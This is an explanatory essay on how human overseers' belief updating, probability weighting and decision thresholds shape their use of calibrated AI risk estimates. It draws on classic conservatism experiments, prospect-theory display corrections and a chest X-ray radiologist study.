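# How Human Overseers' Own Probability Distortions Shape Their Use of AI Risk Estimates

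## From a stated probability to a decision

Many organisations now use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate risks. A hospital's system might give a 90% probability that a patient has a disease, and a bank's system a 5% probability that an applicant will default. Usually a person, here called the overseer, receives the AI's estimate and makes or approves the decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that medical AI tools approved by the US regulator mostly support a clinician rather than operate alone.

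How well this arrangement works depends on both the AI's accuracy and what overseers do with the numbers. Experiments since the 1960s show that most people revise their opinions too little when the evidence is strong. When making choices, they also tend to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The size of these distortions varies a good deal from person to person. An overseer with these habits may respond to an accurate estimate of 90% as if it were 75%.

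An overseer's use of an AI's probability estimate can be divided into three steps. First, the overseer forms a belief about the case from the estimate and whatever else they know. They then give that belief some weight in the choice, and the weight can differ from the belief. For example, a person can accept that a chance is 5% and still act as if it were 11%. Finally, they compare the result with a decision threshold, the probability above which they think it right to act. Overseers need not take these steps consciously or in this order. Separating the steps matters because an error in belief, an unusual weighting and an unusual threshold can all produce the same decision.

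### Odds and Bayes' rule

An AI's probabilities are calibrated if they match frequencies, so that 80% of the cases given a probability of 80% turn out positive. A bank's system that gave every applicant the average default rate would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling applicants apart. Calibration is also a property of a group of cases, so an overseer who has information about one case that the AI lacks may have good reason to choose a different probability, even if the AI's calibration is excellent.

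Evidence is easier to combine using odds than probabilities. The odds of a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so 50% is 1 to 1, 75% is 3 to 1 and 90% is 9 to 1. The strength of a piece of evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If a warning light comes on for 45% of fraudulent benefit claims and 5% of honest ones, its likelihood ratio for fraud is 9.

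Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability, the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. If fraud and honesty were equally likely beforehand, the warning light raises the odds of fraud from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. If only one claim in ten is fraudulent, the same light raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. So an AI that gives a claim a 50% probability of fraud, when the average is 10%, has found fairly strong evidence. An overseer who reads "50%" as "no idea" will miss it.

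Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and on this scale Bayes' rule becomes:

log odds after = log odds before + log likelihood ratio

Independent pieces of evidence add up, but dependent pieces can be worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, gave an example from a murder inquiry in which the suspect is left-handed and the killer struck from behind and to the left. Either fact alone means little, but together they weigh heavily against the suspect. When evidence overlaps, it can instead be worth less than the sum. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray are likely to notice some of the same things, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. An overseer who counts the shared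 part twice shows what Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect.

The economist David Grether turned Bayes' rule into a tool for describing real people by letting each source of information have its own coefficient. In the version that Agarwal and colleagues apply to AI, it reads:

log odds of the overseer's belief = b × log likelihood ratio of the AI's evidence + d × log odds from the overseer's own information

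For someone who follows Bayes' rule, b and d are both 1, and the AI's likelihood ratio is adjusted for any overlap with what the overseer already knows. A coefficient below 1 means the person treats the evidence as weaker than it is. If the starting odds are even and the AI supplies a likelihood ratio of 9, the correct probability is 90%. A person with b = 0.5 gives the evidence half its weight on the log scale, which is the same as taking the square root of 9, and so reaches odds of 3 to 1, or 75%.

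Suppose the overseer's own information puts the probability at 25%, or odds of 1 to 3, and the AI brings independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 to 1, or 75%. If the overseer gives the AI's evidence a weight of b = 0.5 and their own information a weight of d = 1, they end at 50%. Giving the AI's evidence too little weight relative to one's own (b smaller than d) is automation neglect, and giving it too much (b larger than d) is automation bias. If both weights are 0.5, the overseer favours neither source but underweights both, and ends at 63%.

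Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that an overseer whose only fault is automation neglect still decides better with the AI than without it, because they adjust in the right direction, though not far enough. Signal dependence neglect can make the AI's help harmful, because double counting can make the overseer overshoot the right answer.

Grether's coefficients describe behaviour but do not identify its cause. An overseer will show a low b if they wrongly believe the AI is mediocre and reason flawlessly from that belief, or if they know exactly how good the AI is but cannot do the calculation. Agarwal and colleagues explicitly take no position on which of the two explains their data.

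### Conservatism, and overreaction to weak evidence

Conservatism, in this literature, means revising a belief less than Bayes' rule prescribes. Ward Edwards, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, and his colleagues studied it in the 1960s with bags of poker chips. The experimenter described two bags of 100 chips, one mostly red and the other mostly blue in the same proportion, and picked one at random. The participant saw chips drawn from that bag one at a time, with replacement, and after each draw said which bag was more likely and how probable it was.

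Suppose one bag is 70% red chips and the other is 70% blue, and twelve draws from one of them yield eight red chips and four blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that it is the mostly red bag by 70/30, and each blue chip divides them by the same amount, so only the surplus of four reds matters. Those four reds raise the odds from even to about 30 to 1, a probability of 97%. Participants in such experiments gave much lower estimates.

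Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, measured the shortfall with a coefficient like Grether's b, a power to which the participant in effect raises the correct likelihood ratio. A value of 1 is correct, and lower values mean conservatism. Phillips then repeated the task with six editors of the university's student newspaper, as training for a larger experiment, and Edwards reports both sets of figures.

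| Share of the main colour in the bag | Phillips and Edwards, 12 people | Student editors, average of 6 | Student editors, lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1.42 | 0.89 | 0.27 and 1.68 |
| 70% | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.38 and 2.27 |
| 85% | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.40 and 1.20 |

A coefficient of 0.52 turns the correct 97% into 85%. The most conservative editor's coefficient of 0.38 would turn it into 78%, and another editor's 2.27 would turn it into more than 99.9%. The editors' averages depend heavily on this last person, who overshot with every bag. Six people are too few to say much about the typical size of the effect, but they show how much individuals can differ on the same task with money at stake. Phillips and Edwards found that people came closer to the right answer when they stated odds than when they stated probabilities, so some of the apparent stubbornness in people's beliefs may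 be difficulty using the probability scale.

In *Conservatism in human information processing*, a chapter first published in 1968, Edwards (2013) gave a rule of thumb for the whole body of work that people need two to five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should. He thought this was because people could judge single pieces of evidence well enough but combined them badly.

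Phillips's main experiment with the student editors tested this using pairs of letters from their own articles. "Th", for example, began their words about twelve times as often as it ended them. Phillips first asked the editors whether each of 30 pairs came more often at the beginning or the end of a word, and how many times more often. He then described two imaginary bags, one with all the beginnings and one with all the endings, showed the editors ten pairs drawn from one of them, and asked for the odds after every draw. Their answers were extremely conservative, with coefficients of 0.29 when the bag held beginnings and 0.08 when it held endings. But when Phillips used Bayes' rule to combine the same editors' estimates for the single pairs, the results were roughly comparable to the correct ones. This supports Edwards's explanation, but imperfectly, because five of the six editors also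 underestimated the strength of the evidence from single pairs.

Edwards concluded that in military warning systems, people should estimate a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence and a computer should multiply the ratios. In present-day decision support, the AI often provides a finished number instead and leaves the overseer to combine it with everything else, which is the task Edwards thought people did worst.

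A standing objection to generalizing from the bags-of-chips experiments is that the experimenter knows exactly how strong the evidence from each chip is and has told the participant. Outside the laboratory, the strength of evidence is uncertain, and someone who discounts a source of unknown reliability may not be making a mistake. Edwards's report at least partly concedes the point, noting that a finding of conservatism is only as good as the likelihood ratios used to calculate the correct answer. So nobody can call an overseer conservative in using an AI's estimates without good data on how the AI performs on that kind of case.

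The table above also includes an odd result that drew attention in later research. The twelve participants in Phillips and Edwards's experiment revised their probabilities too much (1.42) with the 55% bags, where a single chip is very weak evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, point out that the classic experiments barely tested such weak signals. In the studies that showed people a single symmetric signal, it was always at least 60% accurate. They recruited 500 people online and described two decks of cards, one with more diamonds than spades and the other with the proportions reversed. Participants saw one card from a deck chosen at random and gave the probability that it came from each deck. The card's accuracy as a signal ranged from barely above 50% to about 95%.

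Participants treated the weakest clues as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. They overreacted to clues that were less than 64% accurate and underreacted to more accurate ones. On the log-odds scale, the data fit a curve in which perceived strength equals 0.88 times the true strength to the power 0.76. Under that curve, a clue that should take a person from 50% to 90% takes them to about 83%, and one that should take them to 55% takes them to between 56% and 57%. Although the overreaction to weak clues is proportionally large, it is tiny in percentage points, so it will rarely matter for a single decision unless the case is already close to the threshold.

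Augenblick and colleagues propose that people know which way a piece of evidence points but have only a rough idea of its strength, so they shade their guess of its strength towards a middling value. Two findings fit this account. When the decks were identical and the card therefore carried no information, 96% of participants answered exactly 50%, so they were not reacting to every card regardless of its meaning. The pattern was also stronger among people who scored worse on a short reasoning test, and it weakened as participants gained practice. The same pattern appeared when 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chances from hypothetical match situations. They overreacted to a basket in the first quarter and underreacted to one in the fourth. Prices in sports betting and stock option markets also moved too much on early, weak news, but stopped doing so once the outcome was near.

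It is less clear how far this applies to an AI that prints "90%". Participants had to work out the strength of the clue from awkward counts in decks of 337 or 1,665 cards, whereas the AI has already done a similar calculation. The overseer still has to judge how far to trust the AI and how much of its evidence is new to them, so they remain somewhat unsure how strong the evidence is.

At the least, the result complicates Grether's rule. If people overrate weak evidence and underrate strong evidence, no single b describes a person, and an experiment that uses only confident AI predictions will find more conservatism than one that uses less confident ones. The source of the evidence also matters. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI adoption by human experts*, gave Danish family doctors a test result and an AI prediction of identical accuracy, and the doctors made errors with the AI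 that they did not make with the familiar test. Huang and colleagues argue that a general tendency to compress strong and weak evidence cannot fully explain this. A coefficient estimated with cards, or with another medical test, is therefore a poor guide to how the same person will respond to an AI prediction.

### How probabilities count in choices

A second line of research, mostly in economics, studies how much a stated probability counts in people's choices, rather than what they believe. Participants choose between gambles, or between a gamble and a sure sum, and are told all the probabilities. If a dollar is always worth the same to someone, and they prefer a 5% chance of $100 to a certain $8, they are behaving as though the 5% were more than 8%. Researchers can use many such choices to draw a weighting function, the curve w(p) that gives the weight a probability p carries in a person's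 choices.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, proposed the form that most later work starts from:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets the curvature. At γ = 1, the weight equals the probability. Below 1, the curve is an inverse S, above the true probability at the low end and below it over most of the range. The value 0.71, from *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* (Wu and Gonzalez, 1996), gives the following weights.

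| Stated probability | Weight in the choice |
|---|---|
| 1% | 4% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 90% | 79% |
| 99% | 95% |

The curve crosses the true probability a little below 40%. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that a change in probability counts for more near impossibility or certainty than in the middle of the scale. By the formula, going from 99% to 100% adds about five points of weight, while going from 50% to 51% adds less than one.

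Overseers mostly deal with bad outcomes, and people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones for losses as well as gains. Prelec explains in *The Probability Weighting Function* (1998) that overweighting a small probability makes a lottery ticket more attractive and a rare accident more frightening, while underweighting a large one makes a likely gain less attractive and a likely loss less worrying than it should be. An overseer with this pattern would be too quick to act on a 5% warning and too slow to act on a 90% one.

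A single parameter cannot describe everybody, since a person may be sensitive to differences between probabilities and yet give all of them little weight. Richard Gonzalez and George Wu later used a form with two parameters:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Here γ is again the curvature, and δ (delta) is the elevation, the height of the curve as a whole. On the log-odds scale the formula is a straight line: the log odds of the weight equal γ times the log odds of the probability, plus log δ. Curvature is then the slope. With γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, a probability of 90% counts as 75% and one of 5% as 19%, so the two lie closer together. Elevation shifts everything the same way. With γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the 90% counts as 82% and the 5% as less than 3%. (The same γ gives somewhat different curves in the two formulas, so an estimate made with one should not go into the other.)

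These numbers summarize people's choices, not their beliefs. A person in the gambling experiment has read that the chance is 5% and will say so if asked, but their choices give it a weight of 11%. It would be a mistake to conclude from this evidence that people think a 5% risk is 11%, or to expect a better explanation of the number to change how they weight it. The evidence also comes from people making choices about money for themselves. Whether a doctor or a judge weights probabilities the same way when deciding about someone else, and whether a person's curve is a lasting trait, are separate questions.

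### Telling belief, weighting and threshold apart

The threshold depends on how bad each of the two possible errors is. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a person should act when the odds that the condition is present exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing a disease is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, the required odds are 1 to 9 and the threshold is 10%. If a false alarm is five times as bad as a miss, the required odds are 5 to 1 and the threshold is about 83%.

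A benefits office might use that second ratio because it believes that cutting off an honest household does great harm, while it can recover most fraudulent payments later. If a well-calibrated AI gives a claim a 90% probability of fraud and the officials have no other information, suspending payment is justified, but three officials each let the payment continue.

One of them does not believe the AI's estimate. That person started from even odds, gave the AI's evidence half its weight on the log-odds scale, and arrived at 75%, below the 83% that the office requires.

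Another official fully believes the 90% estimate but weights probabilities using Tversky and Kahneman's curve, with its parameter set to 0.71. Suspending payment is a mistake if the claimant is honest, which has a 10% chance, and continuing it is a mistake if the claimant is dishonest, which has a 90% chance. The official weights these chances as 16.6% and 78.8%. Their ratio is then 4.8 instead of 9, just below the 5 that the office requires to suspend payment.

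The last official believes the 90% estimate and weights it correctly, but thinks a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, so their threshold for acting is 91%.

The three decisions will look identical in the office's records, but the remedy differs for each. The doubter needs evidence about how often the AI has been right, or software that does the combining. That evidence would not help the official who underweights the 90%, because they already accept the figure. A written rule to suspend above 83% might help them, or a different way of presenting the number. The official with the high threshold has read the number correctly but disagrees with the office about the harm done to honest claimants, and they may be right. Showing them a higher number to get the suspension would override their judgement without discussing it, and would make the AI's estimates less calibrated.

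Researchers can start by asking overseers what they believe. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, radiologists marked the probability of disease on a slider and separately recommended whether to follow up. This let the researchers see how beliefs turned into decisions and estimate how heavily the radiologists weighed each kind of error. Huang and colleagues also recorded doctors' beliefs separately from their treatment choices, and they note that beliefs are usually not observed outside experiments. A court or a bank normally records the score and the decision, but not what the overseer believed after seeing the score.

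The officials' stated beliefs identify the doubter but don't distinguish the other two, who would both answer "90%". The official who underweights starts suspending payments at 90.6% and the one with the high threshold at 90.9%, a difference too small to detect in any realistic number of cases. Anyone who uses beliefs and decisions to infer how bad officials consider each kind of error, without accounting for weighting, will conclude that both are especially averse to false alarms.

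A change in the stakes would distinguish the two officials. Suppose both move to a unit where a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, so the office's threshold drops to 17%. The official who weights probabilities along the curve now overweights small ones and acts at about 9% or above. The official who counts each false alarm as twice as bad as the office does waits for 29%. Their errors, which looked the same at the top of the scale, now go in opposite directions. Ordinary casework seldom allows this comparison, since an overseer tends to do one kind of work, in which the stakes vary little from case to case.

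## Measuring and correcting how people weigh AI probabilities

Experimenters can give the same person dozens of choices and vary the sums and probabilities at will, which isn't possible in an office. Economists have long done this with gambles, and Kamada, Wang and Yuizono (2026) did it with an AI's stated accuracy in place of the chance of winning. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tried to cancel the distortion by changing the numbers people see.

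### Choices based on an AI's stated accuracy

In Kamada and colleagues' first experiment, with 91 participants, 12 of 13 choice patterns known from gambles also appeared when the probability was an AI's accuracy.

A famous pair of choices shows such a pattern. Most people prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, yet they prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second choice divides both chances in the first by four, so someone who took probabilities at face value would choose the same sum both times. With AI, the first choice would be between a tool that always earns a company $3,000 and one that earns $4,000 but works only 80% of the time.

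Kamada and colleagues also found that "correct 80%" and "incorrect 20%" led to different choices, although both describe the same AI. Probability weighting could explain the difference if people weigh whichever number they read. On the curve they fitted in their next experiment, 80% counts as 71% and 20% counts as 25%. Someone who reads "correct 80%" would then give a right answer a weight of 71%, while someone who reads "incorrect 20%" would give a wrong answer 25% and might leave 75% for a right one. Another possible explanation is that the word "incorrect" makes people think about losses. Either way, a designer cannot use calibration to choose between the wordings, because a bank's system can truthfully display either a 5% chance of default or a 95% chance of repayment.

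The second experiment measured the curve. Twenty graduate students each gave 165 certainty equivalents, the sure sums they found exactly as attractive as particular gambles. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and someone will receive $100 if its answer is right and nothing if it is wrong. If they would accept $81 but no less in place of this gamble, and each dollar is worth the same to them, they give the 90% probability a weight of 0.81.

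One answer is not enough to measure this weight, because extra dollars usually matter less the more a person has. Someone for whom this effect is mild might accept $79 for the same prospect and still give the 90% a weight of 0.81. Researchers therefore vary the sums while holding the probability fixed to learn how the person values money, and vary the probability while holding the sums fixed to learn how they weigh probabilities. They then find the two curves, one for money and one for probability, that together best fit all the answers.

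Kamada and colleagues obtained a curvature of 0.751. In Tversky and Kahneman's formula, this makes a stated accuracy of 90% count as 81%, 50% as 47% and 5% as 10%. It also reproduces the reversal in the famous gambles. The 80% chance of $4,000 is worth about $2,830, less than the sure $3,000, but the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth about $1,000, more than the $870 for a 25% chance of $3,000. This curvature is close to the 0.71 that Wu and Gonzalez found with gambles, so these students seem to have treated an AI of known accuracy much as they would treat a lottery with known odds.

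Kamada and colleagues fitted the curve to the median, or middle, answer to each question and discarded the spread around it, so 0.751 can't be taken as the curvature of a typical person. If ten of the 20 students had taken the 90% at face value and said $90, and the other ten had said $70, the median would have been $80, which nobody said. The median answers to different questions can also come from different students. Phillips's averages for the student editors hid the same kind of differences. Kamada and colleagues have 165 answers from each student, enough to fit 20 separate curves, which would be more informative about overseers than the one they report.

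### When people have to discover the accuracy for themselves

Kamada and colleagues compare their result with a curvature of 0.35 for AI whose accuracy is not stated. The size of the gap depends on the formula. With a curvature of 0.35 in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, people would treat an assistant that is right 90% of the time as if it were right 36% of the time. The two-parameter formula with an elevation of 1 gives 68%, still far below the 81% from Kamada and colleagues' curve. The gap might suggest that telling people the accuracy removes much of the distortion.

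The evidence behind the 0.35 does not support that conclusion very well. It comes from *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Gutwin and colleagues, 2022), which reanalysed data from an earlier study of assistive interfaces, which offer suggestions or adjust the user's input to match what they probably meant. Cockburn and colleagues predicted from probability weighting that users would rely too much on inaccurate assistance and too little on accurate assistance, and the data fit this prediction. Suwanaposee then tested it in a new experiment, reported in *Cognitive Biases and Perceptual Distortions in Human-Computer Interaction* (2024). Participants typed with five suggestion systems, each with its own fixed probability of offering the word they needed. They looked at the suggestions too often when the system was poor and not often enough when it was good.

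The direction of the error is reasonably well established for suggestions on a screen. Its cause is less clear, because a user who does not know the accuracy has to estimate it, and a sensible estimate from a few cases is closer to the middle than the raw record. Suppose a user initially considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, then sees ten suggestions, nine of them right. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the next suggestion is right is 10/12, or 83%. If only one of the ten had been right, it would be 17%. This user believes what the evidence warrants and weighs that belief at face value. But a researcher who knew the true accuracies to be 90% and 10% and fitted a weighting function to the user's behaviour would get one flatter than the user's actual one.

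A curvature of 0.35 may therefore reflect both uncertain beliefs and distorted weights, whereas stating the accuracy removes at least part of the uncertainty. The two figures also come from different people doing different tasks. Glancing at a suggestion takes a moment's attention and is probably largely habitual. Measuring how much stating the accuracy helps would require an experiment in which one group is told the accuracy and another discovers it, with the same task and stakes for both.

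### Displaying a number that will count as the right one

But if the distortion is in the weights and its shape is known, a designer could correct for it by passing each calibrated probability through the inverse of the weighting function. If people treat a displayed 97% as 90%, then an AI whose calibrated estimate is 90% should display 97%. Nizri and colleagues call this a prospect theory correction, after Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice.

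Nizri and colleagues used Tversky and Kahneman's formula with a curvature of 0.71, which they took from the American respondents in a survey of risk preferences across 53 countries. *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2017) describes the survey. Wu and Gonzalez's value happens to be the same.

The inverse of the formula has no simple expression, but trial and error quickly finds the number to display. For a calibrated 90%, that number is 97%. Raising 0.97 to the power 0.71 gives 0.979, and raising 0.03 to the same power gives 0.083. Their sum is 1.062, which becomes 1.088 when raised to the power 1/0.71, or about 1.41. Dividing 0.979 by 1.088 gives 0.90.

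Nizri and colleagues used an approximation instead:

displayed p ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

For a calibrated 90%, the numerator is 0.9^1.41, or 0.8621. The denominator is (0.8621 + 0.1^1.41)^1.41, or 0.9011^1.41, which is 0.8636. Dividing the two gives 99.8%. The table compares the two methods at other probabilities.

| Calibrated probability | Exact inverse | Approximate formula |
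|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 30% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 70% | 82% | 85% |
| 80% | 91% | 94% |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 95% | 99% | 100.7% |

Nizri and colleagues correctly report an average error of slightly under one percentage point for the approximation, but nearly all of the error falls in the upper part of the scale. The denominator raises a sum below 1 to a power above 1, which makes it smaller. For inputs above roughly 91%, the denominator is smaller than the numerator, so the formula returns more than 100%. A program would have to cap these results, and calibrated probabilities of 92% and 99% would both appear as 100%, although their odds are about 12 to 1 and 99 to 1. The difference between "97%" and "99.8%" is also large in practice for an overseer, since the first allows one exception in 33 cases and the second one in 500.

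Even with the exact inverse, the number people see depends on which outcome the designer chose to name. It turns a 50% chance of rain into 56%, and it would turn a 50% chance of a dry day into 56% too. This is awkward because Kamada and colleagues found that people already react to which outcome is named.

The correction also restores the weight of only one of the two outcomes. For a calibrated 90%, the benefits official who weighs probabilities along this curve should give fraud nine times the weight of honesty. If the official sees 97%, fraud gets its proper weight of 90%, but honesty gets 7.6% instead of 10%, so the ratio is nearly 12. Displaying 95.7% would make the ratio 9. Dividing by the sum in the formula above, without raising it to a further power, gives exactly this figure and can never exceed 100%. Which inverse is better depends on how people compare the outcomes, and gambles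 with one prize are not enough to establish how they do so when both errors do harm.

### The rain and loan experiments

Nizri and colleagues tested the correction with American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They trained one neural network to predict rain from about 145,000 daily weather records from Australia, and another to predict loan repayment from about 255,000 loan records. To calibrate the networks, they used isotonic regression, a method that adjusts the outputs to match observed frequencies without changing the order of the cases. Each participant saw the output of a single version of the AI, in one of five arms:

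- the raw output of the network
- the calibrated output
- the calibrated output with the correction
- the raw output with the correction
- probabilities like those in the calibrated and corrected arm, paired with outcomes drawn at random, so that the predictions were worthless.

In the rain task, 150 people, 30 in each arm, imagined planning an outdoor activity in a place and season where it rains on about half of all days. For each of 20 separate days, they saw the AI's probability of rain and no other weather information. They rated how likely they were to cancel from 1 to 5, found out whether it had rained, and rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. They also had to recall the prediction and the outcome, which kept them from clicking through without reading.

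In the loan task, 175 participants, 35 in each arm, played bank loan officers. They read a borrower's details and rated how likely they were to approve the loan. Then they saw the AI's probability of repayment and could change their rating. They gained or lost up to 10 cents on each of 20 loans, depending on whether the borrower repaid.

Nizri and colleagues calculated the correlation between the AI's predictions and each participant's ratings, then averaged the correlations within each arm. A correlation of 1 means that the ratings rise in a straight line with the predictions, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship.

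Compared with the raw output, calibration alone raised the correlation marginally in the rain task and lowered it slightly in the loan task. Output that was both calibrated and corrected produced the highest average correlation in both tasks. This correlation was significantly higher than in every other arm in the rain task, and than in every arm except corrected raw output in the loan task. Correcting the raw output without calibrating it helped in the rain task but hardly at all in the loan task.

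Participants reported the least trust in the AI with random outcomes, and reported trust did not differ significantly among the other four arms. It also did not change significantly between the first case and the last. Nizri and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to put a number on their trust and that their actions may reveal it better. If so, people trusted the corrected display more than their ratings showed. A simpler reading is that people trusted all four versions about equally and reacted more strongly to more extreme numbers.

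The weak effect of calibration is less surprising given that the raw networks were already fairly well calibrated. On average, the rain network's probabilities missed the observed frequencies by about nine percentage points and the loan network's by about six, and isotonic regression cut both errors to less than one. The approximate correction moves a calibrated 70% by 15 points, so participants in the corrected arms often saw a bigger change than calibration had made. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people would notice if a badly miscalibrated AI were calibrated. Each correlation also rests on just 20 ratings and each average on 30 or 35 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit of calibration.

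### Does a higher correlation mean better decisions?

Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2026), in a shorter conference version under the same title, conclude that the correction adds value both for people who rely entirely on the AI and for people who use it as a secondary aid. A higher correlation does not by itself show this, because correlation ignores the general level of the ratings. A loan officer who lowered every rating by one point would approve far fewer loans, but the correlation would stay the same.

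In the loan task, someone who used the whole rating scale in proportion to the AI's probabilities would have a nearly perfect correlation with them but make less profitable decisions than someone who answered only 1 or 5. Ratings of 4 and 5 both counted as approval, but a 5 doubled the possible gain and loss. Since gains and losses were equal, the most profitable strategy was to answer 5 whenever repayment was more likely than not and 1 whenever it was less likely. With a 70% chance of repayment, for example, a 5 earns 4 cents on average and a 4 earns 2 cents.

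Nizri and colleagues report an average bonus of $0.31 across all participants. The loan network was right about 81% of the time, so a person who answered 5 or 1 according to its prediction could expect roughly $1.20 over 20 loans. A fifth of the participants were in the arm with random outcomes, where this strategy would not have worked, but that explains only a small part of the shortfall. Most people in the loan task evidently earned much less than they could have by following the AI. Bonuses broken down by arm would show whether the correction recovered any of the shortfall, and would be a far better test than the correlations.

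There is also a statistical problem, because the correlation is calculated from the displayed numbers and can change even when people's decisions do not. For example, if a participant sees calibrated probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% and answers 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5, the correlation is 0.95. If the approximate formula stretches those probabilities and the participant gives the same answers, the correlation with the displayed numbers rises to 0.97.

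Stretching can have a larger effect on someone whose answers contain a lot of noise. Suppose a participant's ratings follow the displayed number in a straight line, with random variation around it, and the correlation for those five calibrated probabilities is 0.60. The approximate formula spreads the five numbers about 25% further apart. If the noise stays the same size, the correlation rises to about 0.69. The participant responds more strongly to the AI, even though they have no curved weighting function for the correction to cancel. Any other method that exaggerated the numbers to the same extent would have the same effect, and other researchers have found that overstating an AI's confidence can make people follow it more.

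Nizri and colleagues included the arm with random outcomes to rule out the possibility that the displayed probabilities alone explained the result. The correlation was significantly lower there than in the calibrated and corrected arm, so participants' reactions to the numbers depended on the AI's record. But this shows only that people discount an AI they have watched fail. It does not show whether the gain with a useful AI comes from undoing a distortion or from exaggeration in general. Separating the two would require another arm that stretched the calibrated numbers by the same amount, using a formula unrelated to prospect theory.

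One of their results counts somewhat against the exaggeration account. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and if these were, their raw output already exaggerated the calibrated probabilities. Yet the raw output produced no clear advantage in correlation. However, this exaggeration would have been milder than the correction's, and the study arms were too small to detect a minor effect.

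The loan result may also have a different cause. Participants had a borrower's details and had already committed to a rating when the AI's number appeared, and they may have moved too little towards it because they overrated their own judgement. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people responded too little to AI predictions largely because they overestimated the precision of their own information. Displaying a larger number would move such people towards the AI's estimate, but it would misstate the AI's evidence to people who may weigh probabilities correctly. Overconfidence cannot explain the rain result, because participants in that task had no information of their own beyond the general frequency of rain, so that result is stronger support for Nizri and colleagues' account.

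Even in the rain task, the decision was not much like a gamble, because participants received a flat $1 and nothing depended on whether they cancelled. When asked how likely they were to cancel given a 70% chance of rain, some may have simply translated 70% into a rating of 4. A curvature estimated from choices about money may not apply to such ratings. The curvature varies even among gambles. In *The composition of the choice set modulates probability weighting in risky decisions*, Grubb, Li and colleagues (2023) found that people distorted probabilities more when the set of choices contained a greater variety of amounts.

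### One curve for everyone

Nizri and colleagues acknowledge that taking their curvature value from an existing survey is a limitation, and they suggest estimating it for the specific task or population. In a later book chapter on the same survey data, Rieger, Wang and Hens (2020) describe differences in probability weighting between men and women and between countries with different economies and cultures, which is a reason to expect the curvature to vary. A national figure such as 0.71 also averages over individuals within a country.

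For an overseer who already takes probabilities at face value, the correction introduces an error. In the benefits office, where the threshold is 83%, a calibrated 75% probability of fraud would appear as 87%. An official who distorts along the assumed curve would give that 87% a weight of 75% and let the payment continue, if they compare the weight with the threshold. An official who reads the 87% literally would suspend the payment, although it should continue under the office's rule. Similarly, a calibrated risk of 5% would appear as 1.6%, so a literal reader who wants to investigate anything above 2% would not investigate that case.

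The correction is too small for someone whose distortion is stronger than the curve assumes. A person with a curvature of 0.5 treats a displayed 97% as 73%, well short of the intended 90%. Fitting a curve to each person might avoid both errors, if people's curves are stable enough to measure. Nizri and colleagues did not measure how any participant weighted the original probabilities, so we cannot tell from their averages how many people the common correction helped and how many it pushed too far.

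## Radiologists given AI probabilities for chest X-rays

The rain and loan experiments recorded how participants rated possible actions, not what they believed. Agarwal and colleagues asked professional radiologists for their own probabilities, both with and without an AI's estimate. The answers can be used to estimate how much weight the radiologists gave to the AI and to their own reading.

### The experiment

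The 227 participants read chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. The researchers varied whether participants also saw the AI's probabilities and whether they also saw the patient's clinical history, which consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an academic model called CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and used no clinical histories, so a radiologist with the history had information that the AI lacked.

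The main analysis covers two broad findings. Airspace opacity is a patch of lung that looks too dense and may contain fluid, pus or blood. Cardiomediastinal abnormality means that something looks wrong with the heart or the middle of the chest.

Before starting, participants read about the AI's measured accuracy, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to correctly answer some questions, including one about whether a probability of 80% means 80 cases out of 100. Only 16% of participants later said they thought the AI was inaccurate.

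Radiologists differ a lot in skill and are expensive to hire, so the researchers compared each radiologist with themselves, in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 under each combination of AI and history, and never saw a patient twice. Memory could not affect their answers, but the data do not show how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changes.
- 33 radiologists from a Vietnamese hospital group read the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart. An AI prediction from an earlier session had no visible effect on their answers in a later one, so they had apparently forgotten it.
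- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. They could not remember an AI prediction they had not yet seen, but this design mixes the effect of the AI with the effect of a second look.

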